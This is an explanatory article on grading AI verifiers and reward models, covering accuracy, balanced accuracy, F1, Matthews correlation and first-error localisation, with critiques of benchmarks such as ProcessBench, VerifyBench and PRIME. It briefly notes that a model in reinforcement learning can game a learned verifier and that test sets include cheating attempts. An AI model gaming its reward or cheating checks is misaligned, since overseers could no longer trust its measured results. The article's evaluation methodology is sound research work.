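# How verifiers are graded: accuracy, error localisation and pairwise ranking measures

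## What does a verifier produce, and what can it be graded against?

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether another model's answer, or a single step in its reasoning, is right. Language models produce far more mathematical solutions, computer programs and chains of argument than people can check, and some of these look plausible but are wrong. Verifiers do part of the checking. They also make mistakes, so researchers grade them on benchmarks, which are test sets with a known answer key, called the ground truth.

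### Uses and kinds of verifier

The simplest use of a verifier is filtering, where it accepts or rejects a single answer, for instance before the answer reaches a user or enters a training set.

Verifiers also choose among samples. In a procedure known as best-of-N, a model answers the same question many times and the verifier keeps the answer it scores highest. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, treat this selection as central to test-time scaling, which means spending extra computation when answering a question. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and had a verifier pick one solution per problem. The chosen solutions had the right final answer 78.2% of the time.

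Verifiers are also used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems, a verifier grades each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the approved behaviour more likely. A verifier's mistakes can do more harm in training than in filtering, because the model can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly approves. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on learned step-by-step verifiers as the main source of reward.

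Some verifiers are fixed rules that compare an answer with a reference answer. They take little compute and are hard to fool, but they can reject a correct answer that is written differently from the reference. V and colleagues give the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", which mean the same thing but do not match as text. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *VerifyBench* that the rule-based checker math-verify gave the right verdict on 85.6% of numerical answers but on only 51.6% of answers in words, where a coin flip would get 50%.

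Learned verifiers cope better with variety. A reward model, usually trained on preferences between responses, gives a response a numerical score. A critic model is a general language model prompted to write out its judgement. However, a learned verifier only predicts correctness, and a model in training can game the prediction. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts this with a rule's result, which is "checked rather than predicted".

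Verifiers also differ in what they judge. An outcome verifier judges a whole solution or its final answer, while a process verifier judges the steps. A process reward model (PRM) is a process verifier trained to score each step.

### Five outputs from one faulty solution

Take a small problem. A baker buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs, uses 18 eggs, and packs the rest into trays of 6. How many trays does the baker fill? The right answer is 7. Suppose a model writes:

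1. Five boxes hold 5 × 12 = 60 eggs.
2. After baking, 60 − 18 = 48 eggs remain.
3. The baker fills 48 ÷ 6 = 8 trays.
4. The answer is 8.

Step 2 is wrong because 42 eggs remain. A verifier could report this error in any of five forms, and each form needs a different answer key.

| Output | On the egg solution | Ground truth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | "Incorrect" | A label of correct or incorrect, from a reference answer, tests (for code) or a human check |
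| Numerical score | 0.20 out of 1 | The same label, or a preference pair |
| Label for each step | Step 1 correct, step 2 wrong, steps 3 and 4 open to dispute | A label on every step, usually from people |
| Index of the first wrong step | Step 2 | The location of the earliest error, or a mark that there is none |
| Preference between two responses | Prefers a rival solution that ends in 7 | A pair in which one response is known to be better |

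Some forms of output can be converted into others. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps probabilities of being correct of 0.98, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.85. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to get one score for the solution, which here is about 0.20. A cut-off at 0.5 turns that score into a verdict of "incorrect", and the same cut-off applied to each step marks step 2 as the first error. If a rival solution scores 0.87, the verifier ranks the rival higher. One verifier can therefore be graded with several kinds of test. However, a preference for one response over another can't be converted into verdicts, because both responses could be right or both could be wrong.

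### Where the answer keys come from

A reference answer is mostly reliable ground truth for grading final answers, but it provides little evidence about the reasoning behind them. If step 3 of the egg solution had read "48 ÷ 6 = 7", two mistakes would have cancelled out and the final answer would have matched the reference. Wrong steps behind correct final answers are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read model-written solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of these solutions for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. If a process verifier caught those errors, grading it against final answers alone would count it as wrong.

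A reference answer can also be part of the verifier's input. In VerifyBench, the verifier receives the question, the reference answer and one model-written answer, and has to decide whether the two answers agree. At least two people labelled each case, and their labels are the ground truth. Yan and colleagues found that the language model Qwen3-32B gave the right verdict 95.8% of the time with the reference and 78.9% without it. A verifier's scores with and without the reference are therefore poor guides to each other.

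Step labels cost more and require harder judgements. Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 step labels, by asking people to mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covers steps that are technically valid but misleading or unhelpful, and whoever uses the data must decide whether to count them as positive or negative.

Steps after the first mistake are hard to label too. In the egg solution, step 3 correctly divides 48 by 6 to get 8, but it starts from a wrong number. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps ambiguous, so verifiers tested on their benchmark, ProcessBench, have to find only the earliest error. Even so, their annotators often disagreed, despite having doctoral-level mathematical training. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three out of five annotators chose the same label. Among the faulty Omni-MATH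 solutions that were kept, the first three annotators had all agreed in only 47.8% of cases.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) produced the step labels in *PRMBench* differently, by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct PRM800K solutions to contain specified kinds of error. This gave them a label for every step, 83,456 in all, with much less human work. However, the errors are mostly artificial, and people checked only a tenth of the cases, judging over 92% of those modifications to be correct.

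A "correct" step can mean one that contains no error or one that helps reach the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call these properties validity and utility. Developers often label training data for PRMs automatically, by having a model continue from a step several times and checking whether it reaches the right answer, which measures utility. ProcessBench's experts marked validity, so a PRM trained on such labels can do badly there partly because it learned to predict utility instead.

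Preference pairs need only a judgement of which response is better, so they suit open-ended tasks such as chat. But Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that disagreement among annotators caps accuracy on some older preference sets at 60–70%. For much of their own benchmark, they chose pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in one of two programs. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) go further in *RM-Bench*, where the better and worse responses mostly come from the same model and can differ by a single word. Unit tests, reference answers or human checkers establish which response is better.

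### The two-by-two table

When a verifier gives yes-or-no verdicts and the truth is known, every case falls into one of four cells. Throughout, a positive item is a correct solution or step, and a positive verdict is one that accepts an item. Work on error detection sometimes uses the reverse convention, in which finding a mistake is the positive event, as in a medical test, and all the names below swap.

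Suppose a test set holds 100 solutions, 60 correct and 40 incorrect, and a verifier produces these counts:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution is correct** | 54 true positives (TP) | 6 false negatives (FN) |
| **Solution is incorrect** | 10 false positives (FP) | 30 true negatives (TN) |

Four rates follow.

- The true positive rate is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts: TPR = TP / (TP + FN) = 54/60 = 0.90.
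- The true negative rate is the share of incorrect items that it rejects: TNR = TN / (TN + FP) = 30/40 = 0.75.
- The false positive rate is the share of incorrect items that it accepts: FPR = FP / (FP + TN) = 10/40 = 0.25, or 1 − TNR.
- The base rate is the share of items that are correct: (TP + FN) / (all items) = 60/100 = 0.60.

TPR and TNR each use a single row of the table, so neither would be expected to change if the test set had twice as many incorrect solutions of the same sort. The change would lower the base rate, which describes the test set, not the verifier. Base rates vary widely between benchmarks. VerifyBench has 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect answers, a base rate of 50%, while its harder companion, VerifyBench-Hard, has 291 correct and 709 incorrect, a base rate of 29%. In PRMBench the average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so about 84% of the steps are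 correct.

The two rates can differ widely. Song and colleagues report that ReasonEval-7B, an open PRM, labelled 95.5% of correct steps correctly (its TPR) but only 21.2% of wrong ones (its TNR), so it accepted most wrong steps too. GPT-4o, prompted as a critic, scored 82.9% and 58.2%. Balanced accuracy (the mean of TPR and TNR) and standard F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class) each summarise the four cells in one number.

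Verdicts and step labels fit the table directly, and scores fit it after someone picks a cut-off. An error index fits less well. A verifier that places the error at step 3 of the egg solution is right to reject the solution but has the wrong step, so ProcessBench counts its answer as incorrect. Preferences do not fit at all, because the verifier ranks a pair without accepting or rejecting either member. The ranking is either correct or incorrect, and guessing gets half of the pairs right.

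### Six benchmarks and their headline metrics

V and colleagues' table of benchmarks and metrics is a convenient starting point, but it omits PRMBench and differs in several places from the papers that introduced the benchmarks. The version below follows those papers.

| Benchmark | Task for the verifier | Ground truth | Headline metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Pick one of many solutions to a MATH problem | Final answers (the human step labels serve mainly for training) | Share of problems solved by best-of-N |
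| ProcessBench | Name the earliest wrong step, or answer −1 if there is none | Error locations on which three experts agree | "F1", the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions |
| PRMBench | Judge every step | Known errors inserted into correct solutions, with human spot checks | PRMScore, a weighted sum of F1 for correct steps and F1 for wrong steps |
| VerifyBench | Accept or reject one answer, given a reference answer | Human labels of correct or incorrect | Accuracy |
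| RewardBench | Score two responses to a prompt | Pairs with a known better response | Pairwise accuracy, averaged over sections |
| RM-Bench | Score three good and three bad responses, each in three styles | Unit tests, reference answers and human checks | Pairwise accuracy over nine comparisons per prompt |

The entry for PRM800K needs the most correction because V and colleagues contradict themselves. Their main text gives final task performance as the measure, but their table lists accuracy in classifying steps first. The main text is right about the original work, because Lightman and colleagues state that they evaluate a reward model by its best-of-N search, graded on final answers. PRM800K would also make a small test of error-finding. Zheng and colleagues count only 90 complete solutions in it that suit this purpose, because the solutions in the larger part of its test set stop at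 the first error.

The survey's table lists an "F1 score" for ProcessBench but gives no formula. ProcessBench's F1 differs from the standard one, which is calculated from precision and recall, so a reader who knows the term will misread the entry. The table also lists improvement in final-task accuracy as a ProcessBench metric. This seems inconsistent with the aims of Zheng and colleagues, who object that best-of-N results give only a coarse view of a verifier and depend heavily on the model that wrote the solutions.

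The survey makes the opposite mistake with RewardBench and RM-Bench. Its main text describes their metric as accuracy against reference annotations, which describes VerifyBench instead, while its table correctly lists pairwise accuracy. The survey also puts RM-Bench at roughly 2,000 to 3,000 instances, but the counts that Liu and colleagues give for its four domains add up to 1,327 prompts, and so to 11,943 comparisons.

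Two of the six benchmarks, PRMBench and PRM800K, overlap in a way that can make comparisons between PRMs unfair. PRMBench consists largely of altered PRM800K solutions, and PRM800K is also often used to train PRMs. A PRM trained on it may have already seen the original, labelled version of a test solution. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore excludes every model trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench results.

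## When does plain accuracy mislead about a yes-or-no verdict?

The usual grade for a yes-or-no verifier is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. Accuracy is easy to compute and explain, but it also depends on the test set. If most items belong to one class, a verifier can score highly by always choosing that class.

### The base rate inside accuracy

In the two-by-two table, accuracy is (TP + TN) / (all items). True positives make up a share of all items equal to base rate × TPR, and true negatives a share equal to (1 − base rate) × TNR. Adding the two gives:

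accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × TNR

The verifier in the earlier table had a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.75 on a set that was 60% correct, so its accuracy was 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.84. Accuracy is an average of the two rates, weighted by the shares of correct and incorrect items in the test set.

On a test set of 1,000 solutions, 900 of them correct, a verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1, a TNR of 0 and an accuracy of 90%. A second verifier accepts 765 of the 900 correct solutions (TPR 0.85) and rejects 80 of the 100 incorrect ones (TNR 0.80). Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 84.5%, which is 5.5 points lower, even though it catches most of the errors and the first verifier catches none. Accepting everything gives higher accuracy than a given verifier whenever the ratio of correct to incorrect solutions exceeds that verifier's TNR / (1 − TPR). For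 the second verifier, this threshold is 0.80 / 0.15, or about 5.3 to 1, which corresponds to a base rate of 84% correct solutions.

Sometimes the verifier with the higher accuracy, here the first, is the better choice. Suppose these 1,000 solutions are typical of what a filter will meet in use. Accepting everything makes 100 mistakes, all bad solutions let through. The second verifier makes 155, letting 20 bad solutions through and rejecting 135 good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the user is better off with no filter. The second verifier becomes worth using when letting a bad solution through is about 1.7 times as harmful as losing a good one. Accuracy is therefore a fair measure when the test set has the same mix of good and bad solutions as the verifier's real work and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Benchmarks seldom meet both conditions, since their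 mix usually reflects how their makers collected the items.

### Measures that treat the classes more evenly

Balanced accuracy replaces the test set's weights with equal ones:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

This is the accuracy that the verifier would have on a half-and-half test set with the same kinds of item. The accept-everything verifier gets 0.50 and the second verifier gets 0.825. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, has the same content on another scale:

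J = TPR − FPR = TPR + TNR − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

J is 0 for a verifier that always gives the same verdict and for one that guesses at random, however often the guesser says "correct". It is 1 for a perfect verifier and negative for one that does worse than chance. The second verifier has a J of 0.65. The two measures always rank verifiers in the same order.

Standard F1 starts from one class, which the researcher designates as positive. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of positive items that the verifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

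F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so the score depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. With "correct" as the positive class, the second verifier has a precision of 765/785 and a recall of 765/900, for an F1 of 0.908, while the accept-everything verifier scores higher, at 0.947. With "error" as the positive class, the second verifier has a precision of 80/215 and a recall of 80/100, for an F1 of 0.508, while the accept-everything verifier finds no errors and scores 0. The same verdicts therefore produce opposite rankings, so an F1 score means little unless its author names the positive class.

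Two other measures use all four cells of the table. Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between verdict and truth when both are coded as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Unlike J, the Matthews correlation also depends on how often each kind of verdict is right. Its square (when J is positive) equals J × (a + r − 1), where a is the share of accepted items that are correct and r is the share of rejected items that are incorrect. The correlation is therefore high only if the verifier judges most items of each class correctly and most verdicts of each kind are right. Swapping the class names does not change it.

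Cohen's kappa asks how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the verifier's accuracy, and expected agreement is the accuracy it would reach if it assigned the same number of acceptances and rejections at random. The second verifier accepts 78.5% of items, so its expected agreement is 0.785 × 0.9 + 0.215 × 0.1 = 0.728, and its kappa is (0.845 − 0.728) / 0.272 = 0.43.

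The table below shows the measures for the second verifier on different test sets, with its TPR fixed at 0.85 and its TNR at 0.80.

| Measure | Accepts everything, 90% correct | Second verifier, 50% correct | Second verifier, 90% correct | Second verifier, 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.825 | 0.845 | 0.850 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
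| F1, "correct" positive | 0.947 | 0.829 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| F1, "error" positive | 0 | 0.821 | 0.508 | 0.096 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 (by convention) | 0.651 | 0.475 | 0.178 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.650 | 0.430 | 0.079 |

Only balanced accuracy and J stay fixed. The F1 for errors falls sharply as errors become rare, because false alarms come to outnumber correctly flagged errors. This drop matters to someone who must review every flagged solution by hand, because only about 5% of the flagged solutions in the last column are wrong. But F1 is a poor basis for comparing verifiers tested on different sets.

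Kappa falls in the same way, and it equals J when the set is evenly split between the two classes. It is better suited to comparing two annotators when neither is the ground truth. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that correcting for chance agreement is irrelevant once the truth is known.

Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) report an example of this problem in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*. They asked Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, an open model specialised in mathematics, to judge 1,152 solution steps from PRM800K, counting neutral steps as correct. Only 129 of the steps (11.2%) contained an error. One prompt asked for an immediate verdict and the other asked the model to reason first. The direct prompt had higher accuracy (0.838 against 0.774) but a lower F1 for errors (0.352 against 0.400). Answering "no error" every time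 would have beaten both prompts on accuracy, at 0.889, but with an F1 of 0.

The approximate rates can be calculated from accuracy, F1 and the base rate. The direct prompt accepted about 89% of correct steps but caught only 39% of wrong ones. With reasoning, the model accepted about 79% of correct steps and caught 67% of wrong ones. J was about 0.29 for the direct prompt and 0.46 for the reasoning prompt, so reasoning made the model a clearly better judge of steps even though it lowered the accuracy.

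### Comparing two models with an imperfect verifier

Developers also use verifiers to measure models. The verifier judges many of a model's answers, and the share it accepts is the model's measured pass rate. Collot and colleagues ask which measure best identifies a good verifier (they say "judge") for this purpose.

Their argument takes two lines of algebra. Let x be the model's true pass rate. The verifier accepts a share TPR of the correct answers and a share FPR of the incorrect ones, so:

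measured pass rate = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x

In a comparison of two models, the FPR term cancels, so the measured gap in pass rates is J times the true gap. Suppose the true pass rates are 60% and 70%. The second verifier above has an FPR of 0.20 and a J of 0.65, so it gives measured rates of 59% and 65.5%. A weaker verifier with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.40 has a J of 0.30 and gives 58% and 61%. Sampling noise is about the same for both verifiers, so the weaker one needs nearly five times as many answers per model to separate the models as reliably. The accept-everything verifier has a J of 0 and gives both models 100%.

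The argument assumes that the verifier has the same error rates on both models. Collot and colleagues state this as a limitation and cite evidence that language models favour their own answers and those of related models. Even a small bias can make equally accurate models look different. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 85% of correct answers from either. If it accepts 20% of the first model's wrong answers but 35% of the second's, their measured pass rates are 59% and 65%. This false gap is almost as large as the one measured with the second verifier between models that truly differed by ten points. A high J on a mixed test set does not rule out this bias, so anyone comparing models needs the verifier's error rates on each model separately.

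J also gives only the size of the measured gap, not the noise around it. Two cases from Collot and colleagues show why this matters. In the first, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses, while Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), as well as higher F1 for violations and macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. But A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75), and the paper treats A as the correct choice.

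However, a judge that flags fewer responses also produces a count that varies less from sample to sample. B's smaller noise nearly offsets A's larger gap, so the two judges are about equally good at detecting small differences between models that break the rule at about this rate. Their Matthews correlations are also close, at 0.427 for A and 0.423 for B. At a fixed base rate, Matthews correlation is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of a single verdict, so it ranks judges by how well they detect such small differences.

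The second case counts against the paper's recommendation. Of 1,000 responses, 200 belonged to the target class. Judge A found 50 of them but wrongly flagged 20 other responses, while Judge B found 40 and wrongly flagged none. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 to 0.60, and Collot and colleagues again call this ranking correct. But B has the higher Matthews correlation, 0.41 to 0.35. A would also need about a third more responses from each model than B to detect the same small difference between two models near this base rate.

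Their broader evidence comes from 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models. They picked a judge by each of four measures and checked whether it ranked the models best of the three. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Balanced accuracy's advantage over accuracy grew as the class of interest became rarer in the labelled set. The simulation did not include Matthews correlation. They also drew each judge's TPR and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than chance, which few real candidates would be. The results are a good reason to prefer balanced accuracy to accuracy or F1 when the base rate varies or is unknown. If the base rate is known and similar for all the models, Matthews correlation is the better guide to statistical power.

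### Benchmarks for verdicts on whole answers

Several benchmarks grade yes-or-no verdicts on whole answers, and some share a name. The VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard discussed so far come from Yan and colleagues. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) released a different VerifyBench, subtitled *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Reasoning Verifiers Across Domains*. Two other benchmarks are both called VerifierBench. Shudong Liu and colleagues released one in 2025 together with CompassVerifier, a family of trained verifiers. The other, from Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests whether AI agents can write verifiers as computer programs. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also covers whether an answer's derivation is sound.

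| Benchmark | Test items | Share correct | Accuracy of the best constant verdict | Headline measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | 2,000 | 50% | 50% | Accuracy |
| VerifyBench-Hard (Yan and colleagues) | 1,000 | 29.1% | 70.9% | Accuracy |
| VerifyBench (Li and colleagues) | 3,989 | 45% | 55% | Accuracy and recall |
| PRIME (Wang and colleagues) | 2,530 | Not reported | Unknown | Accuracy on answer and derivation together |
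| VerifierBench (Yin and colleagues) | 4,993 | 31.4% | 68.6% | TPR + TNR − 100, in percentage points |

Yan and colleagues designed VerifyBench so that accuracy would not mislead. They took questions with reference answers from 41 sources, sampled 8,000, and had 22 models answer each one. A language model sorted the answers into apparently correct and apparently incorrect, and people then checked four answers per question. The team discarded items until 1,000 questions remained, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and with equal numbers of numerical, algebraic, multiple-choice and text questions. Because the two classes are the same size, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy of 95.8% corresponds to a J of 0.916.

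VerifyBench-Hard is unbalanced, with more incorrect answers than correct ones. The same team collected about 1.45 million answers from 18 open models and had five strong language models judge them. They kept the cases where the five split three to two, and people labelled a sample of these. The team thinks incorrect answers outnumber correct ones because larger models tend to accept wrong answers.

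A verifier that rejects everything would score 70.9% on this set. GPT-4o scores 72.6%, and Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger relative of Qwen3-32B, scores 70.6%. Neither figure shows how well the model separates what it should accept from what it should reject. GPT-4o's 72.6% could come from a fairly good verifier (TPR 0.90, TNR 0.65, J about 0.55) or from one that rejects nearly everything (TPR 0.10, TNR 0.98, J about 0.08).

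The imbalance also helps to explain why GPT-4o beats the rule-based checker math-verify on the balanced set, by 93.2% to 67.0%, but loses to it on the hard set, by 72.6% to 76.0%. Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers, so suppose that math-verify rejected every wrong answer. Its 67.0% on the balanced set would then mean that it accepted only about a third of the correct ones. At those same rates, it would score about 81% on the hard set, because most answers there are wrong. Part of its lead on the hard set may therefore come from the class mix rather than from a better ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

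The way the team selected the hard cases affects the scores too. Each case was one that at least two of the five filtering models got wrong, so those five models' average accuracy could not exceed 60%, apart from variation between runs. Their average in the results table is 60.6%. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the five, scores 54.7%, and comparing it on this set with a model that took no part in the filtering is unfair. The best scores in the table are 87.9%, from gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, although the paper's text gives the highest score as 72.4%.

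The other VerifyBench reports accuracy and recall for each verifier, and recall, which here is the TPR, is often the more informative. Li and colleagues collected difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology and had QwQ-32B answer them all. The verifier receives the question, a reference answer, and either QwQ's final answer or its full response, which averages over 4,500 tokens. Two annotators and a reviewer labelled each case.

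Its main finding is that verifiers trained for the job have high accuracy but can reject many correct answers. In mathematics, with the full response as input and a verdict of at most eight tokens, the trained verifier xVerify-8B-I had an accuracy of 81.6% and a recall of 55.8%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, had an accuracy of 78.2% and a recall of 92.0%. These figures imply that the general model had the higher balanced accuracy. xVerify's true negative rate can't exceed 100%, so at most 42% of the mathematics answers were correct, and the general model's balanced accuracy is higher for any share up to that limit. Across all four subjects combined, the trained verifier has the higher balanced accuracy, at about 90% against 84%. The version published at the AAAI conference (2026) also describes the trained verifiers as having the highest accuracy but poor recall.

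However, some of the recall figures may be wrong. In every subject, the recall scores of the smallest and largest xVerify models are exactly swapped between the table for short verdicts and the table for long ones, while their accuracies hardly change. This looks like a copying error in one of the tables. The figures for xVerify-8B-I are safer to use because they are almost the same in both.

### When the answer is right but the derivation is wrong

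When labels cover only the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps counts as correct, as with the egg solution whose two mistakes cancelled out. Wang and colleagues call these lucky guesses and found them in 17.0% of the responses they collected to 2,500 science and mathematics prompts.

PRIME gives each solution one label for the final answer and an overall label that also requires a sound derivation. The questions come from university textbooks and exams. To find hard cases, the team had gpt-oss-120b judge each solution eight times and kept only solutions on which its verdicts varied. Eighteen annotators with science or engineering backgrounds then labelled the 2,530 solutions that make up the benchmark.

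The gap between the two accuracies can be wide. CompassVerifier-32B is right about the final answer 88.7% of the time but matches the overall label only 73.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, the figures are 91.5% and 88.6%. On the lucky guesses, CompassVerifier gives the right overall verdict in 4.7% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 45.9%. Every solution in that subset is incorrect under the overall label, so these two figures are true negative rates for one kind of error. Gpt-oss-120b misses more than half of the lucky guesses, which its overall accuracy of 81.6% does not show.

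CompassVerifier scores low mostly because it was built for a different task, comparing final answers. Gpt-oss-120b is at a disadvantage because the selection step kept the solutions that this model judged least consistently. Wang and colleagues do not report how many solutions are correct overall, so readers cannot convert their accuracies into balanced accuracies or work out what a constant verdict would score.

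### Grading verifiers that are programs

Yin and colleagues instead test whether an AI agent can write a verifier. The agent receives a task, such as cancelling a booking or fixing a bug, and has to write a program that outputs PASS for every valid solution and FAIL for every invalid one. The team then runs the program on hidden test cases that include unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat. Before testing any agents, they audited the official checkers that supply the ground truth and dropped 45 of the original 267 tasks because of faults in those checkers or their answer keys.

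With 1,566 PASS cases and 3,427 FAIL cases, a program that always answers FAIL would be 68.6% accurate. Yin and colleagues avoid rewarding such a program by computing TPR and TNR for each task, averaging each rate over the 222 tasks, and reporting TPR + TNR − 100. They call this normalised balanced accuracy, and it equals J in percentage points. A program that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and one that is always right scores 100.

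The scores of 19 models running in the same agent software range from 10.6 (Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini) to 62.1 (GPT-6 Astra). Doubao's plain accuracy would be roughly 68%, no better than always answering FAIL, and GPT-6 Astra's would be about 86%. All 19 models reject invalid solutions (TNR 79.2% to 96.3%) more reliably than they accept valid ones (TPR 21.1% to 70.2%).

Much of that apparent strength comes from programs that reject everything. For each of the nine models with task-by-task records, such programs caused between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections. In one banking task, the agent wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless read-only query that the task allowed. All nine valid test solutions used the query, so the program rejected them all. A program like this looks very secure if it is tested only on attempts to cheat. On coding tasks, 17 of the 19 models accepted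 none of these attempts, yet their normalised balanced accuracies ranged from −25.9 to 76.9.

The negative scores come partly from invalid verdicts, which occur when a program crashes, runs out of time or produces unreadable output. Yin and colleagues keep those cases in the denominators but give no credit for them. A program that crashes on every case of a task has a TPR and a TNR of 0, and the task contributes −100, whereas a program that always answers FAIL contributes 0. This makes sense for software that has to run unattended, but the score then measures reliability as well as judgement. A program that catches its internal errors and answers FAIL counts as giving a valid verdict, so an agent can raise its score through error handling alone.

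## How is finding the first wrong step scored?

ProcessBench, a benchmark from Zheng and colleagues, tests whether a verifier can locate the first error in a solution rather than only judge the whole solution incorrect. The verifier receives a mathematics problem and a solution in numbered steps. It outputs the index of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if it finds no error. ProcessBench counts steps from 0, so the right output for the egg solution, whose second step is wrong, is 1.

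The task stops at the first error because people can disagree about whether later steps are correct, as with the third egg step. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid this problem by labelling prefixes, each of which is the solution up to and including a given step. A prefix is faulty if it contains any error, so every longer prefix is faulty too. The position of the first error therefore determines the label of every prefix, and a benchmark can test for that position alone without losing information.

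### How experts located the errors

Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Models divide solutions into paragraphs very differently, so Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct split each one again into steps of similar size. They then drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. After expert labelling, 3,400 solutions remained in four subsets.

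| Subset | Faulty solutions | Correct solutions | Average steps in faulty solutions | Right final answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 5.3 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 6.8 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 8.9 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 8.6 | 51.8% |

The experts counted miscalculations, invalid deductions and misused concepts as errors, along with missing conditions or justifications that the solution needed. Three experts labelled each solution with a reference solution at hand, and the team added a fourth and then a fifth only when they disagreed. The team discarded roughly 30% of the solutions, mostly because fewer than three experts agreed on a label. The rest of the discarded solutions (under 1%) had a wrong final answer, but the experts found no error in them.

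The last column shows why the faulty solutions outnumber the correct ones. The team began with 500 Omni-MATH solutions that had the right final answer, and the experts found a wrong step in 259 of them. A training method that checks only final answers would have rewarded all 500.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some olympiad-level labels may still be wrong and that the discarded solutions may have come from especially hard problems. Solutions that experts can't agree on are probably hard for verifiers too, so ProcessBench scores are likely somewhat higher than they would be on an unfiltered sample.

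### Balanced F1

ProcessBench scores the two kinds of solution separately. Accuracy on faulty solutions is the share for which the verifier names exactly the right step. Accuracy on correct solutions is the share for which it outputs −1. The headline score is their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty) × (accuracy on correct) / (accuracy on faulty + accuracy on correct)

Zheng and colleagues call this simply "F1". Unlike standard F1, it doesn't change with the base rate, because each of its two accuracies comes from one class only. Accuracy on correct solutions is the TPR. Accuracy on faulty solutions is stricter than the TNR, since a verifier that rejects a faulty solution but blames the wrong step gets no credit. Later papers kept the short name, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that its F1 "always denotes exact first-error localization F1".

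The harmonic mean penalises verifiers that are much more accurate on one kind of solution than the other. Suppose one verifier is right on 95% of correct solutions and 20% of faulty ones, while another is right on 60% and 55%. Both average 57.5%, but their balanced F1 scores are 33.0% and 57.4%. The difference between the average and the F1 score is the square of half the gap between the two accuracies, divided by their average. This is 37.5² / 57.5, or about 24.5 points, for the first verifier and 0.1 points for the second.

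An ordinary average would work badly here because finding the first wrong step is much harder than accepting a correct solution. A verifier that accepts every solution would average 50%, higher than many verifiers that do flag errors.

However, the penalty can favour the less useful verifier. In the original tests on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted every correct solution and located 7.7% of the errors, for a balanced F1 of 14.3%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.5% by locating 40.6% of the errors, but it accepted only 33.2% of the correct solutions. Used as a filter, the second model would discard two-thirds of the correct solutions, while the first would discard none and still catch a few incorrect ones.

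### What guessing scores

Balanced F1 is 0 for a verifier that accepts every solution, because it locates no errors, and for one that flags every solution, because it accepts no correct ones.

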